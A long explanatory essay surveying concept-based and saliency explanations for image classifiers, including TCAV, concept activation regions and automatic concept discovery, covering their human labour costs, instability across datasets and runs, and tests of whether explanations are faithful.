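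The TCAV score describes a whole class. Each picture has its own derivative, but using it to check an individual prediction would confuse sensitivity to a concept with the concept's presence. A positive derivative means only that more stripes would raise the "zebra" score, so a white horse without stripes could have a large positive derivative.

Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before it, so its gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every picture. A TCAV score computed at that layer can therefore only be 0 or 1.

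The repetition in step 7 is necessary because even a random set of pictures produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues typically ran the procedure 500 times and used a two-sided t-test, with a correction that halves the significance threshold. The test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" at one layer.

A small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs passes easily. The runs also vary the random pictures but not the concept pictures, so they can't show whether another person's pictures of stripes would have given a different result.

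### What a person has to supply

| Task | What Kim and colleagues did | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and name concepts | Colours, textures, objects, gender and race; diagnostic signs for a medical network | All of it, with expert knowledge in medicine |
| Find concept pictures | 30 per concept from a search engine for the class "dumbbell"; labelled datasets for many others | A short search, or none if labels exist |
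| Find random pictures | Any pictures, without labels | Almost none |
| Train and repeat | Typically 500 runs | None |
| Choose layers | All layers of one network, the last three of another | One decision, then a score to read for each layer |
| Check the CAV | Sorted other pictures by their similarity to it | A look at both ends of the list |

For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough for TCAV to rank "arm" above the other concepts. This ranking agreed with earlier visualisations of what the network had learned for the class, which showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

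Defining medical concepts takes more expertise. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, using the signs doctors look for at each level of severity as concepts, and discussed the results with a doctor. For mild disease, the score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe level. The network also often overrated mild cases as moderate, an error consistent with this unexpected score. The score can't show which mild cases the network overrated.

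Many later studies take their concept pictures from densely labelled datasets, in which annotators have marked many concepts in every picture. Broden is the most commonly used, according to Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). It combines four datasets and covers over 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Two of its sources, ADE20k and Pascal, contain 19,733 and 10,103 pictures with labelled objects and parts. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, a typical Broden concept has about 50 examples.

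Marking concepts throughout a dataset takes far longer than collecting example pictures of each concept. People in Ramaswamy and colleagues' user study took a median of 46.2 seconds to mark which of 32 concepts appeared in a picture and guess the network's label. At that speed, marking 32 concepts throughout ADE20k would take about 250 hours. Collecting 30 pictures for each of 32 concepts means approving 960 pictures, which would take about half an hour at two seconds each. Both estimates are rough, because a search also returns unsuitable pictures and outlining objects takes longer than ticking boxes.

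The dense labels do have the advantage of recording what else is in each picture. Someone with 30 photographs of striped animals won't know how many also show grass without checking.

With either approach, the labour depends on the number of concepts, not the number of predictions. The same 30 pictures of stripes will do for every class, whereas a person has to read new saliency maps for each class. The computing also takes little time. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* reports that computing a network's features for ADE20k and Pascal took less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and that each linear model took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Programs can also propose the concepts, in which case people name them afterwards.

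### Different example pictures, different explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on its probe dataset, the pictures that define its concepts. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset and once with Pascal.

The explanation in this experiment was a simple model fitted to predict the network's label from the concepts in a picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while with the Pascal dataset they were plaything and road. The Pascal explanation of "corn field" included a dog.

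Their second method was NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with the two datasets. One was named for pool tables with ADE20k and for horses with Pascal. The supplement to the version submitted for review gives 69 instead of 60, but either number is about half.

For TCAV, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared each concept's directions across the two datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was only about 0.08, even though the classifiers recognised their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Similarity reached 0.27 for "ceiling" and was slightly below zero for "rock".

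A similarity of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors at that angle would give derivatives of the same sign only 53% of the time. Gradients in a trained network aren't random, and Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors without reporting how far the TCAV scores changed, so this shows only what could happen. Still, the low similarity makes a single CAV look like a very weak basis for accepting or rejecting a prediction.

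Differences between the datasets plausibly explain these results. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close-ups of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues also measure how well each dataset suits the network. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it to reproduce the network's original predictions on the probe pictures. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, even though it could use all the network's features, not just the labelled concepts. They recommend probe pictures that resemble the training data, but admit that few labelled datasets exist. Thirty pictures from a search engine may not resemble the training data.

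### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room. This is doubtful if the network recognises the room more reliably than the fixtures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well classifiers learn concepts and classes. They used average precision, which is high when a classifier scores the correct pictures above the others, and normalised it so that rare and common concepts were comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as plumage and 65.9% for species.

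The researchers tested whether the concepts that explain a class are easy to learn. They took ten random scene classes and the five most important concepts for each, as chosen by IBD, a method that breaks a prediction down into concept vectors. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the class they explained. Every class had at least one such concept, and for "bathroom" and "kitchen" all five were harder. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts "toilet", "shower" and "screen door" scored 39.9%, 18.8% and 9.6%.

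Some of these differences are tiny, such as 38.0% for "ride" against 38.3% for "water park". The comparison also favours the classes, because the scene network was trained specifically to recognise them. The concept classifiers were linear models on features from a network trained for other labels, and some had little more than ten positive examples. Using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference, but the shortage of examples remains, so the results don't prove that the scene network can't recognise a shower.

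If a linear classifier can't recognise a concept at the chosen layer, the concept's CAV is mostly noise, so users should check the classifier's accuracy on new pictures before interpreting the TCAV score. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80% to 95% in *Explaining Explainability*.

### How many concepts people will use

Existing methods use hundreds of concepts or more, and NetDissect uses all 1,197 in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to test how many concepts a person can handle. Each participant got one type of explanation, based on 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or on ten example pictures without concepts. Participants given concepts marked which ones they saw in a photograph, and a program used their answers to calculate explanation scores for four possible scenes. All participants then guessed which scene the network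 had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People shown more concepts took longer and were worse at recognizing them, and their guesses were no better. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have hurried. The researchers gave the 32-concept group five pictures instead of ten because the full task was too long and overwhelming.

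The advantage of concepts over example pictures is also very small compared with the standard deviations between participants, which were 22 to 30 percentage points. It was this small even though the test was easy, since Ramaswamy and colleagues included only photographs for which a correct list of concepts would give the network's label.

When people saw how much accuracy an explanation gains from more concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The paper therefore recommends staying below 32. The participants were crowd workers with little knowledge of machine learning, and an engineer looking for faults might accept more. But 32 concepts can't cover 365 scenes in much detail, so somebody has to choose which concepts to leave out.

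### Scores that change between runs

A new set of random pictures gives a new CAV, even when the concept pictures stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. They proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew.

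The explanation lies in counting only signs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model a picture's computed derivative as normally distributed around its true value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The chance that it comes out positive is then

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.05, the chance is 69% with 100 pictures and 94% with 1,000. If $\mu$ is zero, it is 50% with any number of pictures. A class with many such borderline pictures will have an unstable score however much data the user adds.

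In the zebra example, changing the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a turn of about 16 degrees, makes picture 3 negative and picture 4 positive, but the class score stays at 4/5. A stable class score can therefore hide reversals for individual pictures, and these would make a check of individual predictions less reliable.

The two teams disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. Schnoor and colleagues reply that each run then has fewer pictures, so its CAV is noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. They prefer training one CAV on all the pictures and replacing the yes-or-no vote with the graded vote $\Phi(\sqrt{N}S/\sigma)$. If the standard error is 0.4, derivatives of 0.2 and −0.2 count as 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 1 and 0. In their model, another setting of the same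 method matches the average of the repeated runs with about a third less variance.

The graded vote seems the better remedy, because it gives little weight to a derivative near zero, which is weak evidence. Both remedies are automatic, but neither makes up for a poor choice of concept pictures.

### Entangled concepts and choices of layer

The person who collects the pictures names the CAV, but it can encode more than the name suggests. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. If most of the striped pictures are also red, the CAV for "striped" may respond to red as well, and its TCAV score will then include the network's sensitivity to red. Using photographs of zebras to define stripes would be worse, because the concept would include everything else about zebras and almost guarantee a high score for "zebra".

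Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV can expose such associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the photographs of CEOs showed suits and ties.

The meaning of a CAV also depends on the counterexamples used to train it. Kim and colleagues often trained a CAV for stripes against pictures of dots and meshes rather than random pictures. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that this method shows which of several concepts matters most, but not whether any of them matters at all. In a study of skin-cancer classification, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of counterexamples could substantially change what a CAV meant, and that entanglement made some results uninterpretable.

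They also find that CAVs for the same concept at different layers can't have the same effect on the network, and that a CAV can depend on position, representing "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. They still consider CAVs useful, but recommend testing several layers, comparing related concepts and visualising the effect of position, all of which give a person more to read.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that an accidental correlation between concepts can distort their measured importance. They trained a network to classify skin lesions, then tested its reliance on a timestamp that had never appeared in its training pictures. Across the test sets, they varied how often the timestamp appeared with another mark that the network had learned to use. The standard CAV method gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, and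 its share varied this widely even between neighbouring test sets. With 18 concepts and classes sharing the total, an equal share would be 5.6%.

Rane and colleagues argue that the correct value is zero, which is debatable because an unfamiliar mark can affect a network that never learned to rely on it. But the network was the same throughout, so the swings must come from the test pictures or the fitting of the CAV.

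Their own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the outcome together and assigns shared variation to the strongest contributor. It gave the timestamp less than 1%. In simulations, its error levelled off at about 250 pictures. But every picture needs a label for every concept, which brings back the labour of dense annotation.

A list of concepts can also be incomplete. TCAV shows that a concept is related to a class, but a more important one may be missing. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which measures how much of the network's accuracy a second model can recover from the concepts alone:

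$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{chance}}$$

If the network is 90% accurate, predictions from the concepts alone are 60% accurate and chance is 10%, completeness is (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63. A low value means the user should look for more concepts, but it doesn't show which ones. The score also doesn't have to rise steadily as concepts are added. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the output depends on whether an odd number of features is present, so completeness is 1 when all the features are known and 0 when any one is left out.

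### Concept activation regions

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because a network is trained to separate its classes, without labels for the concepts.

Their example has four classes, which can be placed at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), lions at (1, −1), zebras at (−1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the lions and cows. The averages of the striped and unstriped animals are both (0, 0), so subtracting them gives no direction either. The network therefore has no CAV for stripes, even though it places striped and unstriped animals at different points.

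Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two sets of activations are close together. For activations $h$, they compare the average closeness to the $n$ concept examples $p_i$ and the $n$ counterexamples $q_i$:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(h, p_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(h, q_i)$$

This is positive near tigers and zebras and negative near lions and cows. In practice, a trained support vector classifier with a curved boundary marks out the concept's region. The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside that region.

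They compared both scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human annotations.

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings. Concept activation regions, an alternative to TCAV's concept activation vectors (CAVs), take more work and computing time, however. Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 examples and 200 counterexamples per concept, and the counterexamples can't be random pictures because they must lack the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computing time for the regions grows with the square of the number of random pictures, while for CAVs it grows in proportion to that number.

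The table's comparison also favours TCAR, because TCAR counts how many of a class's examples show the concept, which is almost exactly what the annotations record. TCAR doesn't use the class score, so a network that recognised wing colour perfectly but ignored it when naming the species would get the same TCAR scores as one that depended on it. TCAV is designed to measure the concept's effect on the prediction. For checking a single prediction, though, TCAR's region has one clear advantage over a CAV's derivative, because it can indicate whether that particular picture shows the concept.

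## How much of the labour can be automated

To check a "wolf" prediction by its concepts, someone or something has to do four jobs:

1. Find candidate concepts, such as fur, pointed ears and snow.
2. Name them, so that a group of white patches becomes "snow".
3. Detect them in the picture at hand.
4. Judge whether the network should rely on them.

Nanda and colleagues argue that this manual work makes most explanation checks unsuitable for large-scale use. Programs can now do most of the finding and detecting and some of the naming, but people still do nearly all the judging.

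### Finding candidate concepts

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, is the usual baseline for later methods. A person supplies only pictures of one class. ACE cuts these into superpixels, resizes each patch to the network's input size and records the activations. It then clusters the activations, treats each cluster as a concept and computes a TCAV score for it.

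Resizing a patch distorts its shape and hides its original size, and the padding around it adds noise. ACE also discards patches that don't fit a cluster, without measuring how much information this loses. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, address both problems with a method called ICE. It runs whole pictures through the network and factorizes the activations:

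$$V \approx SP, \qquad S \ge 0,\ P \ge 0$$

$V$ has a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel. Each row of $P$ is a concept's direction, and $S$ records how much of each concept is present at each position.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and the program finds the direction (1, 1) for mouths and (1, 3) for eyes. A position with activations (3, 5) then contains two units of "mouth" and one of "eye". Clustering would have to assign the position to one or the other. If the class score weights the channels by 0.5 and 0.2, a unit of "mouth" adds 0.7 and a unit of "eye" adds 1.1. The position contributes 2 × 0.7 + 1.1 = 2.5, the same as the original activations give: 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.5.

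Real factorizations are only approximate, but the program can run the rebuilt activations $SP$ through the rest of the network and count how many predictions change. By this measure, clustering lost the most information. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by only 2% to 5%.

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues return to cutting up pictures, but with a much better tool. Their method, HU-MCD, has five steps.

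1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts, divides 400 pictures of a class into regions.
2. The classifier processes each region separately. A mask travels through its layers along with the picture, so the program doesn't have to paint over the surroundings.
3. The program groups regions whose activations lie near the same low-dimensional subspace. It sets the number of groups to the average number of regions per picture.
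4. It finds the main directions within each group, so a concept can have several directions instead of one.
5. It divides the class score among the concepts and a remainder that no concept covers. These parts add up exactly to the score.

SAM learned from outlines that people had annotated, so the method relies on human labour that others have already done. For the class "tailed frog", the method found human hands as one of the concepts, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. Few people using TCAV would think to collect pictures of hands to explain why a model classifies an image as a frog.

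Other methods take their concepts from text descriptions. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers up to July 2023 and found such concepts only in models designed around them. Newer methods apply them to models that are already trained. One is ConEx, which Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) describe as fully automatic.

1. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes of each class. For "golden retriever", these include floppy ears and a black nose.
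2. GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever matches a phrase, looks for each attribute in pictures of the class.
3. The program keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the pictures and pass a 20% threshold for overlap with the object itself.
4. It computes a concept activation vector for each attribute by subtracting the average activations of 100 regions showing other concepts from those of 100 regions showing the attribute.

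For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this produced 3,602 concepts, although an appendix also gives the number as 4,602.

ConEx can miss background cues that HU-MCD can find. A language model asked to describe a wolf probably won't mention snow, and snow behind the animal would probably fail the overlap test anyway. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using coherent, human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of incidental background. But if the classifier relies on the background, the user needs to know. Segmenting the pictures, as HU-MCD does, seems clearly better for finding cues that nobody expected.

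### Naming them

ACE, ICE and HU-MCD all produce unnamed groups of picture regions. Zhang and colleagues designed a test of whether people can make sense of such groups, and the two later teams used versions of it. Participants see a picture with one region highlighted, and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by examples. They choose the concept that matches the region. They also describe concepts in one or two words.

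| Study | Participants | Method | Correct matches | Concepts marked recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one of three settings | 157 in all | ICE | 74.4% | – |
| | | Clustering | 66.3% | – |
| | | Principal component analysis | 37.8% | – |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | 41 | HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| | | ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| | | MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |
| Elisha and colleagues | 58 | ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
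| | | ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| | | MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Choosing a single concept at random would be right 20% of the time. Principal component analysis, a factorization that allows negative amounts, preserved the network's predictions slightly better than ICE, but people found its concepts much harder to match. ICE's advantage over clustering was statistically significant in only one of the three settings.

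MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends, works on a grid of positions instead of outlined regions. Grobrügge and colleagues noticed that MCD's concepts were often recognisable but too similar to tell apart. When they counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the others, MCD's share fell from 50.3% to 38.4%, and HU-MCD's from 67.1% to 61.0%.

The table can't show whether ConEx or HU-MCD is easier to understand, because Elisha and colleagues didn't test HU-MCD, and ACE's score differs by more than 15 points between two studies with nearly the same design. Even with the best methods, people failed to recognise about three concepts in ten. Matching is easier than naming, because a participant can match brown fur to brown fur without knowing whether the network responds to the colour or the texture.

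Naming concepts by hand is slow but feasible. Participants in Grobrügge and colleagues' study saw 75 concept explanations in about 30 minutes, or one every 24 seconds, including the matching task. At that speed, one person could name ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in about 67 hours, for roughly £400 at the study's basic rate of pay. This is a rough estimate for everyday objects; medical images would need an expert, and careful users would want several people to name each concept.

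ConEx avoids this work because each concept starts as a phrase. Participants rated its concept sets for ten classes at 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. These ratings are hard to interpret because the study reports none for other methods. They also don't measure whether the classifier uses the concepts, since a language model's list of golden retriever features would fit the class well even if the classifier ignored all of them.

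A language model can also name concepts that a program has discovered. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for text in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. One language model reads passages in which a concept is active and writes a short description. Another uses the description to highlight matching words in new passages. If its highlights differ from the places where the concept is active, the description is poor or the concept has no clear meaning.

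Sun and colleagues use the mismatch to train a new, more readable classifier, so their method isn't post-hoc. But they adapted the test from work on explaining neurons in existing language models, and it could presumably also check the names given to an existing image classifier's concepts.

### Detecting them in a picture

Once a concept has a direction or subspace, a program can detect the concept in a picture by comparing that direction or subspace with the picture's activations. To test how well this works, Elisha and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each concept's vector and new image regions showing that concept. On ResNet50, a standard network, ConEx scored 0.68, MCD 0.56, ACE 0.53 and ICE 0.49. They devised this measure and encoded the test regions with ConEx's own procedure, which probably favours ConEx.

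Within ConEx, vectors computed from outlined regions scored 0.68 on average over three networks, while vectors from the whole pictures that TCAV users normally collect scored 0.59. The score was 0.55 with 10 examples per concept, 0.68 with 50 and 0.71 with 200. Good outlines therefore seem to matter more than adding examples beyond the first 50.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) describes U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), a method that needs no example pictures of the concepts. The user supplies a list of words, called a concept bank, and some unlabelled pictures. CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, compares each picture with each word. U-ACE then tests how well the classifier's activations can reproduce CLIP's scores for each word. If they can't, the classifier may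 not represent the concept, and U-ACE treats the score as less reliable.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between CLIP's representations of the picture and the word, and let $\cos\alpha$ measure how well the classifier reproduces the scores. U-ACE's estimate of the concept's activation, and the error around it, are

$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\sin\alpha$$

Suppose $\cos\theta$ is 0.3 for two words, but the fit is good for the first ($\cos\alpha = 0.9$) and poor for the second ($\cos\alpha = 0.2$). The estimates are then 0.27 ± 0.42 and 0.06 ± 0.93. U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the concepts, and pulls the weights of concepts with large errors towards zero. If these errors were typical of each word across all the pictures, the second word's weight would have about a fifth of the prior variance of the first's.

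This caution matters more as word lists get longer. Piratla and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting with one relevant concept, the chance that ordinary regression ranks that concept first falls exponentially as the number of concepts grows. In a small experiment, they added 50 irrelevant animal words, and U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts highly.

U-ACE's explanations were also less sensitive to the choice of pictures. Its importance scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.19 between ADE20K and Pascal, compared with 0.41 for TCAV. The change was also 0.41 for a regression on human annotations, so careful labelling doesn't remove the problem that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

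CLIP may not know the vocabulary of a specialised field, a limitation Piratla and colleagues acknowledge. People may still have to provide labelled examples of the signs of disease that radiologists look for.

### Judging them

Grobrügge and colleagues' program found the hands in the frog pictures, but a person had to recognise that hands are bad evidence for a frog. Piratla and colleagues tested whether U-ACE could help someone find such cues. They ranked 2,020 words by their importance to each of 40 ImageNet classes. Annotators had already identified at least one irrelevant feature for each class, such as a door for "doormat".

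| Words read per class | Classes in which U-ACE listed the known cue | Words read for all 40 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 400 |
| 25 | 33 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 36 | 2,000 |

Reading 2,000 words to find 36 bad cues is very little work. But the test was easier than real use, because the words came from the notes of annotators who had looked for these cues. Piratla and colleagues suggest that automatic captions could supply the words instead. They measured how many of the known cues U-ACE found, but not how many words that were not bad cues a reader would have to dismiss.

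Judgements can at least be reused. Once a person has rejected "hands" for "tailed frog", nobody needs to judge that pairing again for later frog pictures. A language model could perhaps make the easy judgements, but none of the three teams tested this. Such a model wouldn't help much with debatable cases like the cabbage butterfly on its leaf.

### What the automation saves

None of the papers on HU-MCD, ConEx and U-ACE reports a measured saving in hours, annotations or money. Grobrügge and colleagues say that SAM can reduce manual labelling, but give no figure.

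ConEx has 3,602 ImageNet concepts with 100 example regions each, or about 360,000 regions. Approving them by hand at two seconds each would take roughly 200 hours, and drawing the outlines would take far longer. But collecting pictures for 32 concepts, about as many as most people want to read, takes only half an hour. Automation therefore saves the most time when there are more concepts than a person would want to read.

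The computing takes little time by comparison. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,000 machine hours to test three kinds of factorization, at ten sizes each, on 1,200 classes, or about 100 seconds per fitted explanation.

The main objection to automatic discovery is that it replaces labelling with interpretation. A person looks at a group of patches and works out whether they show stripes, instead of collecting pictures of stripes. Sun and colleagues warn that some discovered concepts may have no meaning, which fits the large share that participants couldn't recognise.

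Nanda and colleagues reply that a check for errors doesn't need readable concepts, and they give up readability so that a program can do the whole check. This is a good answer if the aim is only to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, since a score can be useful for that even if people can't interpret it. But people can't reject a concept they don't recognise, so the program has to learn from the training data which concepts belong to which class, and it may learn irrelevant ones, such as snow for wolves.

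## Whether the explanation shows what the model used

A person or program judging the evidence for a prediction sees that evidence only through the explanation. If a network relied on the snow but the saliency map highlights the wolf's face, even a perfect judge will accept the prediction. The check therefore depends on premise 1, that the explanation is faithful.

### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

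Researchers usually don't know a trained network's true reasons for a prediction, so they have nothing to check an explanation against. An expert's annotation is a poor substitute for those reasons. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that a doctor can reach a diagnosis from medical signs while a network reaches the same one from a watermark. A map highlighting the medical signs would then be plausible but unfaithful to what the network used.

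Many researchers instead test explanations by deletion, which means covering the region that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the class score falls. This test fails when evidence is redundant. Suppose a network labels a picture "wolf" if there is snow on the left or on the right. If a picture has snow on both sides, covering one side doesn't change the label, so whichever side the researcher covers first seems not to matter.

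Deleting part of a picture also makes it unnatural. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn that networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so the score may fall because of the grey patch rather than the missing evidence. Because the altered pictures differ from ordinary inputs, a developer can also train a model to respond differently to them, so that the explanation doesn't reveal the model's reliance on a forbidden feature.

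Some researchers retrain the network on pictures with the supposedly important features removed. But if the original network used the snow and the retrained one does equally well using the fur, they will wrongly conclude that the snow didn't matter. More convincing tests start from a case where researchers already know at least part of what a correct explanation would show.

### Randomised networks

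A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map of a bird should differ from a trained network's. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures.

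Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative derivatives to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation that Selvaraju and colleagues used to recover fine detail, failed for the same reason. The detail that makes these maps attractive therefore depends little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

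With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several more layers were randomised. This happens because the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline image. With a black baseline, the map of a white handwritten digit on a black background has the shape of the digit for any network. A person who accepts "bird" because the map looks like a bird could easily accept a map from an untrained network.

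Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and failing it isn't conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. It used pictures of several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. When a picture shows a single object in the middle, a map presumably has few other places to highlight.

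### Planted cues

Zhou and colleagues built a test with a more specific right answer.

1. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and gave each photograph a random label, positive or negative.
2. They altered part of every positive photograph by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue.
3. They trained a network to predict the labels, and repeated this 100 times with different species and alterations.
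4. For the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate on new pictures, they measured how much of the map's importance fell on the altered region.

With $s_i$ for the importance of pixel $i$ and $R$ for the region, the measure is

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

The labels have to be random. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds with planted backgrounds, and found that a network could be accurate using either the animals alone or the backgrounds alone, so a map that highlighted the animals might have been right. With random labels, the bird carries no information about the label, so an accurate network has to use the region and the share should be close to 100%.

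None of the five methods came close to this consistently. They were gradient saliency, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the importance on regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, compared with the 40% a random map would place there. Pixels inside the regions therefore got a little over three times as much importance as pixels outside them, which is informative, but 31% of the importance still fell on pixels that had nothing to do with the label.

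The maps were also better at showing that a network relied on the presence of a watermark than on its absence. A network can reasonably answer "negative" because there is no watermark, but a map can highlight only pixels that are in the image. A reader who sees the bird highlighted may think the network used sensible evidence and accept the prediction.

Maps would be most useful for revealing less visible cues, because people are likely to miss them, but none of the methods could do this reliably. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a network that has to use a known cue and check that their method highlights it. This is good advice, and it takes little manual work because a program can plant the cue.

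### Cues that nobody suspects

In practice, users don't know which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it moved more than 85% of pictures from other classes into that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10% for every cue and class.

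They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They scored visual similarity, where 1 means identical and values above 0.75 count as high. All the pictures in this comparison contained the tag.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
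| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as much when the network doesn't use it as when it does, and for dogs, gradient saliency highlights it slightly more when the network doesn't use it. A bright tag therefore gives a user little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

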